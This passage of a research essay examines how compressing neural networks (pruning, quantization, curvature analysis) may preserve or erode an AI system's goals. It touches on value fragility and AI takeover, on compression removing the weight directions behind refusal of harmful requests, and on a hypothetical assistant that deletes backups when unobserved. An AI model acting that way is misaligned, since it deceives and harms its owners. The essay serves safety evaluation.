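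The spectra also differ in shape from those of scientific models, where each eigenvalue is smaller than the last by a similar factor. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, report that the eigenvalues of well-trained image and language models instead follow a power law, falling in proportion to some power of their rank, which gives the spectrum a much longer tail. If each eigenvalue is a third of the one before, lowering the cut-off a hundredfold adds about four directions, however many there were already. Ji and colleagues computed Fisher spectra for all 144 components of Pythia-1B at 154 stages of its training, using prompts in which the model had to close brackets correctly. When they lowered the cut-off a hundredfold, the number of directions above it grew roughly fifteenfold.

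Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found another slow decline in eigenvalues, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The eigenvalues fell roughly as one divided by their rank, at least from the 2nd to the 80th. They describe how the output probabilities respond to changes in activations, so they can't be compared directly with spectra for weights.

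Ji and colleagues found no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest, just as there is none in scientific models. The longer tail makes the choice of tolerance matter more, because a slightly stricter tolerance can add a very large number of directions.

### Sloppy data

The theory of sloppy models explains sloppiness by the thin ribbon of predictions that a smooth model can produce. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that this explanation cannot apply to deep networks. Their co-authors include Transtrum and Sethna, who helped develop the theory. A large enough network can fit any labels, including random ones. If it sorts 50,000 images into ten classes, its predictions are 50,000 lists of ten probabilities. Each list has nine free numbers, so the possible predictions fill a space of 450,000 dimensions.

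Networks nevertheless pass through only a small part of that space during training. Mao and colleagues draw on experiments with many networks trained on the image collection CIFAR-10. The networks had 0.6 million to 50 million weights and differed in architecture, training algorithm and settings. At many points during training, the experimenters recorded the class probabilities each network gave for every image, then computed the distance between every pair of records. A two-dimensional map of the records captured about 71% of the pairwise structure, and a 50-dimensional map captured about 98%. All the networks started near the point where every class is equally likely and moved towards the correct labels along similar routes.

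Even linear networks, which have no non-linear functions between their layers, traced a similar surface, although they did not fit the labels perfectly. Mao and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in the data, which all these networks had in common. They found that collections of images, text and sounds are what they call sloppy, meaning that a few patterns account for most of the variation and the strengths of successive patterns are spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

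In a linear model, gradient descent learns strong patterns in the data faster than weak ones. Each step removes a share αλ of the remaining error along a pattern, where α is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's strength. Suppose that α is 0.5, that the strongest pattern has λ = 1, and that each further pattern is weaker by a factor of 2.72. After 100 steps, training has removed practically all the error along the first pattern, 60% along the fifth and 0.6% along the tenth. The predictions of two models that start from different weights will therefore have changed mainly along the same few patterns. After 10,000 steps, 46% of the error along the tenth pattern is gone, so longer training changes the predictions along more dimensions. The number of dimensions also depends on the size of the random initial weights relative to the weights that solve the task. If the initial weights are relatively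 large, the models start far apart and their paths spread out more.

The mathematics covers linear regression and some related models, and its extension to deep networks is based on how similar the surfaces look. Data also can't be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues proved that a deep linear network has two separate groups of non-zero eigenvalues even when all patterns in the data are equally strong. This separation comes from the architecture, and the ratio between the groups is about equal to the number of layers. A sevenfold ratio in a seven-layer network is tiny compared with the range Granziol measured.

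Singh and colleagues provide evidence that the inputs matter. In their theory of linear networks, the largest eigenvalue depends on the share of examples in the most common class. This prediction held fairly well when they added a non-linear function, but failed as soon as they stopped standardizing the images to make all patterns equally strong. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) instead proposes that the eigenvalues cluster because a real network is a slightly distorted version of a more symmetric one.

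A task can create sloppiness in biological networks too. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, studied how cells in a fruit-fly embryo could best read their position from the activity of two genes. Some combinations of the thresholds for reading this activity mattered at least ten times as much as others. They computed these differences directly from measured gene activity, so the differences are a feature of the problem the embryo has to solve. As in the models Gutenkunst and colleagues studied, the sloppy directions generally do not line up with individual components, so a biologist cannot assume a gene is dispensable just because the network is sloppy.

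If Mao and colleagues are right, compressing a network depends on the data used even more than reducing a scientific model does. A scientific model's smoothness limits its predictions throughout the range where it is smooth. A network has no comparable limit, so a weight change that hardly affects ordinary text could greatly affect unusual requests. The 98% figure does little to rule this out, because two networks can be close over a whole collection of images and still differ on a few of them.

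### Exact redundancy and the volume law

The two-weight network has an eigenvalue of zero whatever the data, because doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged for every input. Larger networks have many such symmetries. A linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, but its outputs depend only on the product of its two weight matrices, which has 7,840 entries. At least 71,560 independent directions in weight space, or 90% of the total, therefore have no first-order effect on the outputs.

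Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, puts such redundancy at the centre of its account of learning. It considers all the weight settings near the trained one whose loss is higher by at most ε, and asks how quickly their volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε the volume law is

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m, called the multiplicity, matter less when ε is very small. The table shows four ways the loss of a two-weight model might rise when the weights move by a and b from their trained values.

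| Rise in the loss | Region with a rise of at most ε | Area proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Disc | ε | 1 |
| a² + 0.0001b² | Long ellipse | 100ε | 1 |
| a² + b⁴ | Flattened oval | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| a² | Strip | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

Making the curvature for b ten thousand times smaller makes the area a hundred times larger but leaves the exponent at 1. The exponent changes only when the curvature is exactly zero. If every weight has some curvature of its own, λ is half the number of weights. Redundant weights lower λ, so in this sense it measures how many parameters a trained network effectively uses.

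Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect the coefficient to quantization. Suppose that a model has d weights and that rounding uses a grid with spacing h. Each cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d. If the cell around the trained weights is to fit into the region of tolerable loss, its volume can be at most about ε^λ. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

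bits per weight ≈ log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

With no redundancy, λ/d is ½, and a hundredfold stricter tolerance requires about 3.3 extra bits per weight. If λ is a tenth as large, it requires only 0.33 extra bits. Urdshals and colleagues present this step as an informal argument, and it has a gap, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still extend beyond a narrow region. In the strip from the table, an ordinary square grid needs about twice as many bits per weight as the formula suggests, because its spacing must be fine enough for a.

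To test the relationship, they used copies of Pythia models saved during training (checkpoints), with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 nats. They also estimated the local learning coefficient by letting the weights move randomly around their trained values, with a pull towards low loss, and averaging how much the loss rose. Checkpoints with higher coefficients needed finer rounding. For each model size, the relationship was close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.98) over the range of checkpoints they fitted, which excluded some checkpoints.

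The result is weaker evidence for the theory than the close fit implies. Both quantities rise during training, and the required precision gives similar curves when plotted against the number of training steps, so anything else that grows during training might explain the pattern just as well. The tolerance of 0.5 nats was also generous, since it allows perplexity to rise by a factor of 1.65. Other kinds of compression gave less regular results. Low-rank approximation mostly followed the expected trend, although the largest model levelled off late in training. The curves for removing attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) were too irregular to compare.

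These estimates are open to doubt. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates depend on settings for which the theory gives no usable values. Ji and colleagues found that under standard settings, the random wandering moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the region around the trained model. When they kept their samples within a region where predictions hardly changed, the estimate was essentially the number of Fisher directions above a cut-off, and the correction for effects beyond curvature was typically about 0.03%.

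At very small tolerances, exact redundancy determines how much a model can be compressed. At the tolerances we can currently test, a direction with extremely small curvature behaves just like a redundant one. The distinction still affects whether a result extends to new inputs, because a true symmetry holds for every input, whereas a small eigenvalue has been shown only for the inputs used to compute it. The local learning coefficient can't separate the two cases for a particular behaviour because it is a single number for a whole model on one body of text.

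### From curvature to pruning

Curvature-based pruning is older than any of these theories of deep networks. If δ is a small change of the weights, g the gradient of the loss and H the Hessian, the loss changes by approximately

g·δ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ.

At the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the second-order term accounts for most of the change in loss. Deleting a weight of size w changes it by −w, so if h is the curvature of the loss for that weight, the loss rises by about ½hw². LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced this rule around 1990 under the name "optimal brain damage". Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 raises it by only 0.005. Pruning the smallest weights first would remove the 0.1 weight before the other, even though removing it raises the loss 100 times as much.

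The rule treats each weight separately, although a change in one weight can often compensate for the loss of another. Hassibi and Stork took this into account in 1993 with "optimal brain surgeon". Their method sets one weight to zero and chooses the changes to all the others that make the quadratic cost as small as possible. For weight number q, the cost becomes

w² / (2(H⁻¹)_qq),

where (H⁻¹)_qq is the entry for that weight in the inverse of the Hessian. Suppose that two weights, 1 and 0.5, multiply two inputs whose squares average 1 and whose product averages 0.9. Deleting the second weight on its own costs 0.125. The inputs are so similar that raising the first weight to 1.45 makes up for most of the loss, and the cost falls to 0.024.

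The same formula applies to rounding. If both weights are 0.4 and must become whole numbers, rounding both to the nearest value, 0, raises the loss by 0.304. Rounding one to 1 and the other to 0 raises it by only 0.044, because the errors largely cancel. Nagel and colleagues built a quantization method on this principle in 2020.

A language model's full Hessian is far too large to invert. Current methods such as SparseGPT for pruning and GPTQ for quantization keep the quadratic measure of error and the compensating changes, but apply them to one layer or block at a time. Because only each layer's outputs need to be preserved, the required matrix contains just averages of products of the layer's inputs, which take little compute. If one of those inputs stays at zero throughout the calibration data, all the weights that multiply it have zero curvature, and the method can delete them with no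 measured increase in error.

Treating layers separately also ignores how their errors interact. Granziol and Juarev tested this by multiplying the full Hessian by random vectors and comparing the results with those from each layer's own block. In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the error was 94% as large as the correct answer. In a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for writing code, the approximate and correct vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. Other studies have found Hessians to be nearly block-diagonal. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this structure emerges in simple untrained networks as the number of output classes grows. The findings may be compatible, since many small interactions between layers can add up to more than the large terms within one layer.

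Layer-by-layer methods still work well enough for 4-bit models to keep most of their average performance. Part of the reason may be that curvature averages are stable. Granziol and Juarev found that using 30 times as much text from the training distribution hardly changed Pythia-160M's curvature spectrum, which would explain why small calibration sets are sufficient. This stability applies to more text of the same kind, though, and a calibration set with no harmful requests won't reveal which weights matter for refusing them.

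### Single critical weights

The directions that matter usually mix very many weights, but there are exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a language model's ability to write text. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and accuracy on standard questions fell to the level of guessing. Such a weight produces an exceptionally large activation, and a single pass through the model can locate it.

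Granziol describes related work by Dettmers and colleagues (2022), who found that in models with more than about 6 billion parameters, a handful of activation dimensions reach up to 20 times the usual size. They stored those dimensions in 16 bits and everything else in 8.

A critical weight is the extreme case of a stiff direction that coincides with a single coordinate. It is easy to protect once found, and its loss is easy to notice because the model stops producing sensible text. The loss of a weight that only affected how a model responds to rare requests would be harder to notice.

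### How far the analogy goes

Network weights have no physical meaning, unlike the reaction rates in Transtrum and Qiu's cell-signalling model. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, so a direction in weight space that remains after simplification has no built-in interpretation.

The eigenvalues also depend on the arbitrary scaling of the weights, much as a scientific model's eigenvalues depend on its units. In the two-weight network, u = 20 and v = 0.1 give the same outputs as u = 2 and v = 1, but the largest eigenvalue is 400 instead of 5. For compression, the size of the change that a method makes to the weights is still a natural scale.

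Large changes are a more serious problem. At u = 2 and v = 1, the sloppy direction raises u by two units for every unit it lowers v. A step to u = 2.2 and v = 0.9 changes the output only from 2 to 1.98. The quadratic formula gives an error of zero however far the step goes, which implies that v could be deleted if u rises to 4, but the output would then be 4 × 0 = 0. To keep the output at 2, the weights have to follow the curve uv = 2, which never reaches v = 0. The manifold boundary method follows a curved path, but pruning usually does not.

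Ji and colleagues measured how large a random change Pythia-1B can tolerate. They altered one component at a time, and a change passed if the KL divergence on the bracket task stayed below 0.02 nats and the changes in loss and accuracy stayed within set limits. When they moved the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, the quadratic formula was accurate to within 0.04%, and nearly every component passed all 256 random trials. At 10%, 88.5% of the combinations of component and training stage passed every trial, and at 20% only 52% did. Rounding the nine-weight layer in the opening example to 4 bits moved its weights by about 8% of their typical size, and pruning it moved them by about 20%. Compression methods change weights more carefully than random trials do, but they also change every component at once.

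## What would it mean for a system's goals to survive?

Ji and colleagues accepted a modification to a model if it barely changed the model's predictions on a bracket-closing task. This is a workable test for bracket closing, where there is a right answer to check. A goal also governs choices the system has not yet faced, so researchers need to decide what counts as preserving a goal before they can test whether a simplified model has preserved it.

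### Four standards

A company might use a software assistant to look after its computers. When a disk fills up, the assistant can delete temporary files, ask the owner what to remove, or delete old backups. If the company replaces the assistant with a compressed version, it will want to know whether the new version has the same goals.

The weakest standard is equal average performance. Suppose the original and simplified systems each handle 95 of 100 test cases correctly. If they have no failures in common, they behave differently in at least 10 cases, even though their averages are equal. Hua and colleagues found such offsetting changes in quantized models.

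A stricter standard requires the original and compressed versions to make the same choice in every tested situation. Both might delete temporary files in all 100 tests. But on a machine without temporary files, the original would ask the owner, while the compressed version would delete the backups. The tests would miss this difference if every test machine had temporary files.

Comparing how the two versions rank all their options would reveal that difference. But they could still rank the options identically on every test machine and differently on a later one. For example, the original might recognise a backup by its contents, while the compressed version looks for the word "backup" in the folder's name. Their rankings would then differ on a machine where the backup folder is named "old stuff".

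The most demanding standard is that the simplified system behaves as the original would, even in situations nobody has tested. This is closest to what people usually mean by having the same goals, but no finite set of tests can establish it without further assumptions.

Exact agreement is also unnecessary, because a switch between two nearly tied options is weak evidence that a system's goals have changed. A good comparison therefore needs to count the differences and measure how much each one matters.

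### Goals as choices and goals as representations

On one view, a system has a goal if it acts, across many situations, in ways that tend to bring about a certain result. On another view, a goal is an internal representation of a result that guides which actions the system selects. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) describes human values in this second way, as physically represented in human brains.

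If goals are patterns of choice, a simplified model has to keep the original's dispositions, including those that no test has triggered, but its internal workings can be completely different. A distilled student with half as many layers could then have exactly the same goals as its teacher. If goals are representations, the simplified model has to keep the relevant internal states and their influence on action. A student that made the same choices using different internal states might not have its teacher's goals.

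Behavior and internal representations can both be misleading evidence that a goal has survived. An assistant whose goal is to keep data safe and one whose goal is to avoid complaints will treat backups the same way until they have a chance to delete some unnoticed. Examining their internals might distinguish them. But compression could also preserve a model's representation of a request as harmful while breaking the link between that representation and refusal. A researcher who found the representation intact would then wrongly conclude that the goal had survived.

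The two views differ less as the range of choices widens. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) studies agents that learn how valuable each action is without building an explicit model of their environment. For a single goal, different environments can give the same values and the same best actions. The paper proves that if the values cover a suitable set of goals, only one model of the environment fits them all, and it gives a procedure for recovering that model. The result is about an agent's knowledge, not its aims, but it shows that enough behaviour can determine something internal, whereas a narrow set of tests leaves far more possibilities open.

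### What a simplified description must keep

Reinforcement learning theory has a precise version of the problem. It usually describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

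The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. When g is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally from then on.

State abstraction simplifies such a problem by treating several states as one. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) distinguish five types by what the merged states must have in common. They restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*.

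| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged problem also best in the original? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions for every action | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Keeping the best action everywhere isn't enough. For example, two rooms might each have a box that the agent should open, one holding a reward of 10 and the other a reward of 1. The best action is the same in both rooms, so the last rule in the table allows the agent to merge them. When planning from outside, the agent then expects the same reward in either room. If the door to the richer room is slightly harder to open, it will choose the poorer one.

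In an example from Walsh and colleagues, a state has two coordinates, along with a colour and a counter. Preserving the value of every action requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving only the best action and its value requires just the two coordinates. A single coordinate is enough to identify the best action, but an agent that plans with that coordinate alone ends up with a worse policy. Likewise, a compressed model that copies the original's choices may work well when it only has to repeat them, but be a poor basis for planning or further training.

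The same issue arises for a world model, which a planner uses to predict the results of its actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model needs to be accurate only where its errors would affect the planner's calculations. For an action a in state s, the planner computes

r(s, a) + g × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′),

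where r is the reward, p is the probability of each next state s′, and v is the planner's estimate of how good that state is. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions v, if this quantity comes out the same in both whenever the planner averages it over a policy's actions.

Suppose a robot leaving a room is equally likely to reach the kitchen or the hall, and v is 3 for both. A model that gives the kitchen a 90% chance and the hall 10% still has an expected value of 3, so it is value equivalent to the true environment. Now suppose the planner must also handle a second task, where the kitchen is worth 1 and the hall 0. The true expected value is 0.5 but the model's is 0.9, so the model is no longer value equivalent.

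The chosen policies and functions play the same role as the quantities of interest in a scientific model. Each independent policy or function added leaves fewer acceptable models. For a problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the transition probabilities contain 360 free numbers. With four independent policies and five independent functions, at most 200 remain free, and with the same four policies and ten independent functions, only the true model is left.

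Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on two small grid games and a pole-balancing task. They trained some models to be value equivalent and others to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then let an agent plan with each. In the grid games, the value-equivalent models led to better policies at every model size when the functions came from randomly generated policies. The advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity.

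### How much small errors can cost

A simplified system will usually get its action values slightly wrong, and there is a reassuring limit on the damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that if every action value is wrong by at most e, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value loses at most

2e/(1 − g).

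The proof compares the action the agent takes with the best one. The agent may have overrated its own choice by up to e and underrated the best action by up to e, so it loses at most 2e on a single choice. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted total is 2e × (1 + g + g² + ...) = 2e/(1 − g).

With e = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of that maximum.

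The guarantee is weaker when the agent also merges states. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, considered merging states whose action values differ by at most e. The values calculated in the merged problem can then be off by up to e/(1 − g), and substituting this error into Singh and Yee's formula gives a bound of 2e/(1 − g)². With the same numbers, the bound is 200, which guarantees nothing because it is twice the highest possible total. To bring the bound back down to 2, the action values of merged states could differ by at most 0.0001.

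A small loss can also hide an important failure. Singh and Yee point out that if an agent's only task is to reach a distant goal, discounting may make reaching it look barely better than never reaching it. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth less than 0.007 now, so an error of 0.01 is enough to make the agent ignore it.

The bound also requires e to be the largest error for any action in any state, but tests normally measure the average error over a sample. An average of 0.001 could come from an error of 1 in one case out of a thousand and no error in the rest.

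### Search finds the largest errors

The gap between typical and largest errors grows with the number of options a system considers. Suppose that N options are equally good and that the system scores each with an independent error from a bell curve with standard deviation s. The option with the highest score is then simply the one with the largest error. As Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, puts it in his model of selection, the winner's overestimate is s times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. For large N this is roughly

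s × √(2 ln N).

The formula follows from the thin tail of a bell curve. The chance that an error exceeds z standard deviations shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), so among N options the largest error lies near the point where N × exp(−z²/2) = 1. For a million options the formula gives 5.3s, and the true figure is about 4.9s. If tests show a typical error of 0.01, the largest error among a million options is about 0.05, so the e in Singh and Yee's bound must be at least about that large, and the guaranteed maximum loss rises from 2 to 10.

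Choosing an overrated option isn't necessarily a mistake. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which discusses the problem for randomized experiments, notes that regret depends only on true outcomes. If all the options are equally good, picking the most overrated one causes no regret. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, the best-scoring option out of a million is overrated by about 3.4 standard deviations, but its true quality is also about 3.4 standard deviations above average.

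Search does harm when a few options are terrible and the system rates them highly. Suppose 10 options in a million would be disastrous and the system scores them above all the others. If it samples 100 options, it has a 0.1% chance of finding one of them. If it samples a million, it will almost certainly find one and choose it.

In best-of-N sampling, a common kind of search with language models, the model writes N answers and a reward model, trained to predict human preferences, chooses among them. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that results got worse beyond N = 16 when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree. Compressing a reward model could add further errors, which might hardly matter for N = 4 but become serious for N = 100.

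*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how badly a planner can do with a model that is almost entirely correct. A simulated cart can collect a modest reward on the left of a track, while a wall blocks the way to a larger reward on the right. The faulty model leaves out the wall and is exact everywhere else. At each step, the planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and takes the first action of the best one. With the true model, it goes left and earns 17.77. With the faulty model and the wall at position 8, it drives into the wall in every episode, keeps pushing, and earns 0.02.

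The wall affects this task only by blocking access to the larger reward, so the model's one error made the wrong plan look best.

### Is value fragile?

*Value is Fragile* applies a similar worry to goals themselves. Yudkowsky's argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Human values have many components, such as wanting novelty, wanting feelings to correspond to real events, and caring about conscious experience.
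2. Some of these components are necessary, in that the others cannot make up for the loss of one.
3. A powerful system shapes the world according to the goals it has, and has no reason to supply a component that those goals lack.
4. The missing component will not reappear by itself, because it does not arise in every possible mind.

It follows that a future shaped by goals missing one of the necessary components would contain almost nothing of value. Yudkowsky accepts that many components could be lost individually without ruining everything, but thinks there is more than one whose loss alone would.

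He supports the second premise with thought experiments. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one ideal experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery but not discovery itself would give itself the feeling without discovering anything. A third mind might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure such a mind is possible. For the last premise, he argues that human boredom comes from our particular evolution. Most other goal-directed systems would explore only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

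How much is lost by leaving out one component of a goal depends on how the components combine. Suppose a system divides 100 units of resources among ten goods. If the total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, an equal division gives 31.6. Leaving out one good and dividing everything equally among the other nine gives 30.0, a loss of about 5%. If the total is instead the product of the ten amounts, leaving one out reduces it to zero. The thought experiments make the product seem right for a few components, but they rely on intuitions about extreme cases, and nobody has measured how human values combine.

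The effect of a small change in values also depends on how powerful the system is. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. A compressed chatbot that answers questions is far from extreme optimization, so the argument gives little reason to expect disaster from rounding its weights today. It becomes more relevant as systems search more widely and people correct them less.

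One reply distinguishes adding a wrong goal from omitting a right one. Suppose a system maximises U + W, where U represents the complete set of human values and W something irrelevant. If W can vary by at most one unit, the system never gives up more than one unit of U to increase W. *On the fragility of values* concludes from this kind of reasoning that values are fairly robust once someone has specified them fully, but fragile while they are being defined. Small rounding errors may resemble an added W, provided they stay small for every option the system can find. Pruning a whole mechanism, as Transtrum and Qiu did with the cell's response to nerve growth factor, is more like omitting part of U.

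A network may also encode the same value in several places, so damage to one copy need not destroy it. If three copies each had an independent 10% chance of being lost, all three would be lost only one time in a thousand. But compression does not damage copies independently. Many methods look for duplicated information because removing it has little effect on performance, and if the calibration data never involve a particular value, every copy of it appears unnecessary.

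A more hopeful reply relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different learners arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. If honesty or harm is such a concept, a compressed model will tend to keep it, since it needs the concept to predict ordinary text. Simplification would then be less likely to destroy the concepts people use to express their values. Keeping those concepts wouldn't guarantee that the model still acts on the values, because it needs the concept of honesty just as much to predict what a liar will write.

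### How much can tests establish?

Suppose that a compressed model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of about

3/n.

A set of tests with no failures rules out any failure rate that would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred this way takes 299 tests, one in a thousand takes 2,995, and one in a million takes about three million. Even at a rate of one in a million, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily.

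These figures apply only if the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of the same harmful request give much less information than a thousand separate requests.

Developers can learn more from each test by measuring the probabilities of answers than by sampling answers. Suppose that compression raises the chance of a harmful answer to some request from 0.01% to 1%. Fifty sampled answers would all be harmless about 60% of the time, but comparing the two models' probabilities would reveal the hundredfold increase. Because the original model serves as the reference, a program can make this comparison over millions of requests without a human to judge the answers. The comparison tests only whether the compressed model matches the original, so it doesn't detect faults that both models share.

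*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to make forecasts for more requests than were tested. It estimates how likely each tested request is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the ten highest estimates. In its formula, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by a constant factor. If the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among a hundred requests and 10⁻⁶ among a thousand, the factor is 6/8, or 0.75, and the forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 requests is about 0.0004.

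They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Such forecasts can help decide where to look harder, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a serious risk. The method also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests.

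Smoothness makes errors easier to find by sampling, because a smooth function that is badly wrong at one point must also be wrong nearby, but it helps much less when a model has many inputs. Aguilar Martín calculates how much it helps. Suppose that two models' predictions can each change by at most 5 units for every unit of change in the input, and that they differ by 1 at some point. They must then differ by more than 0.1 throughout a surrounding region. With one input, that region is at least 0.18 wide if it lies away from the edge of the input range. With ten inputs, its guaranteed volume is only 0.18¹⁰, or about 4 parts in 100 million of a cube with sides of length 1. Language models have far more inputs, so random tests could easily miss the region.

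All of these limits apply only to situations like the ones tested. In the cart experiment, random driving hit the wall in 1.1% of runs, so a test of 40 random runs would miss the error 63% of the time. Three million random runs would almost certainly have found it, but a tester would still have estimated the collision rate at about 1%, while the planner using the faulty model hit the wall every time.

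## Can a direction that hardly matters on average decide how a system acts?

It can, because the Fisher matrix is an average over inputs. A direction in weight space that a model relies on only in rare situations looks sloppy on ordinary data, so a compression method that uses the average will treat it as safe to discard. Experiments on memorized text and rare image classes show losses that fit this pattern. The most detailed of them did not test values, though, so its relevance to goals depends on whether values work more like general reasoning or like rare facts.

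### Stiffness depends on the inputs

A dataset's Fisher matrix is the average of the Fisher matrices of its inputs. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) define a separate Fisher matrix for each of a model's skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical information, by averaging only over inputs that call for that skill. Their derivation assumes that the original model performs the skill perfectly. The loss of skill then equals the KL divergence between the original and altered models on those inputs, so the skill's Fisher matrix estimates that loss well when the changes to the weights are small.

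A direction can therefore be stiff for one skill and sloppy for another. Suppose that a share p of all inputs are of some rare kind and the rest are common. The overall matrix is

F = (1 − p) × F_common + p × F_rare.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Let p be one in a million, and let one direction have an eigenvalue of 0.001 on common inputs and 50 on rare ones. Moving the weights a distance d along this direction changes the output by about ½ × eigenvalue × d². The table shows the effect when d = 0.2.

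| Inputs | Eigenvalue | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.001 | 0.00002 nats |
| Rare | 50 | 1 nat |
| All together | 0.00105 | 0.00002 nats |

If the rare input is a harmful request that the model declines 90% of the time, a divergence of 1 nat can lower that rate to about 24%.

Suppose a compression method can save the same amount of memory by discarding either this direction or another whose eigenvalue is 0.01 on every input. For the same shift, discarding the other direction would change the average output by 0.0002 nats, about ten times as much as discarding this one. The method therefore discards the direction that controls the refusal.

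Collecting more ordinary data doesn't solve the problem. A calibration set of 1,000 texts has only a 0.1% chance of containing any of the rare inputs, but even a perfect average over all inputs would give the direction an eigenvalue of 0.00105, well below 0.01. The ranking changes only if the rare inputs count for more than their natural share, which is one reason to add safety examples to calibration data.

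If one input in ten depended on the same direction, its average eigenvalue would be about 5, and no sensible method would discard it. The argument therefore applies much more to dispositions a model rarely uses, such as how it answers a request for help with a weapon, than to its everyday politeness.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, estimated separate Fisher matrices for harmful requests and for science questions in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The stiffest direction in each block of weights accounted for 49% of the measured curvature on harmful requests, but only 27% on science questions. This fits Granziol's finding that the spectrum depends on the inputs. However, Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the two spectra were and not how far their directions overlapped, so the result doesn't establish the worked example's assumption that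 the stiff directions for refusal are sloppy on science questions.

### Removing the low-curvature parts of a model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested what low-curvature directions do. They split a model's weight matrices into components, removed the ones with low average curvature, and recorded which abilities suffered.

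The full Fisher matrix of even one layer is too large to compute, so they used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices. A averages the pairwise products of the activations entering the layer, and G averages the pairwise products of the gradients at its outputs. Multiplying an eigenvector of G, as a column, by an eigenvector of A, as a row, gives a component with the same shape as the weight matrix. The component's approximate curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. Any weight matrix is a weighted sum of such components.

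If G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature keeps only the component with curvature 12 and deletes the other three. Merullo and colleagues ranked components by curvature alone, whereas optimal brain damage also considers the size of the deleted weight.

They worked mainly with OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training data are public, so they could check which passages it had memorized. They computed the curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text and edited two matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

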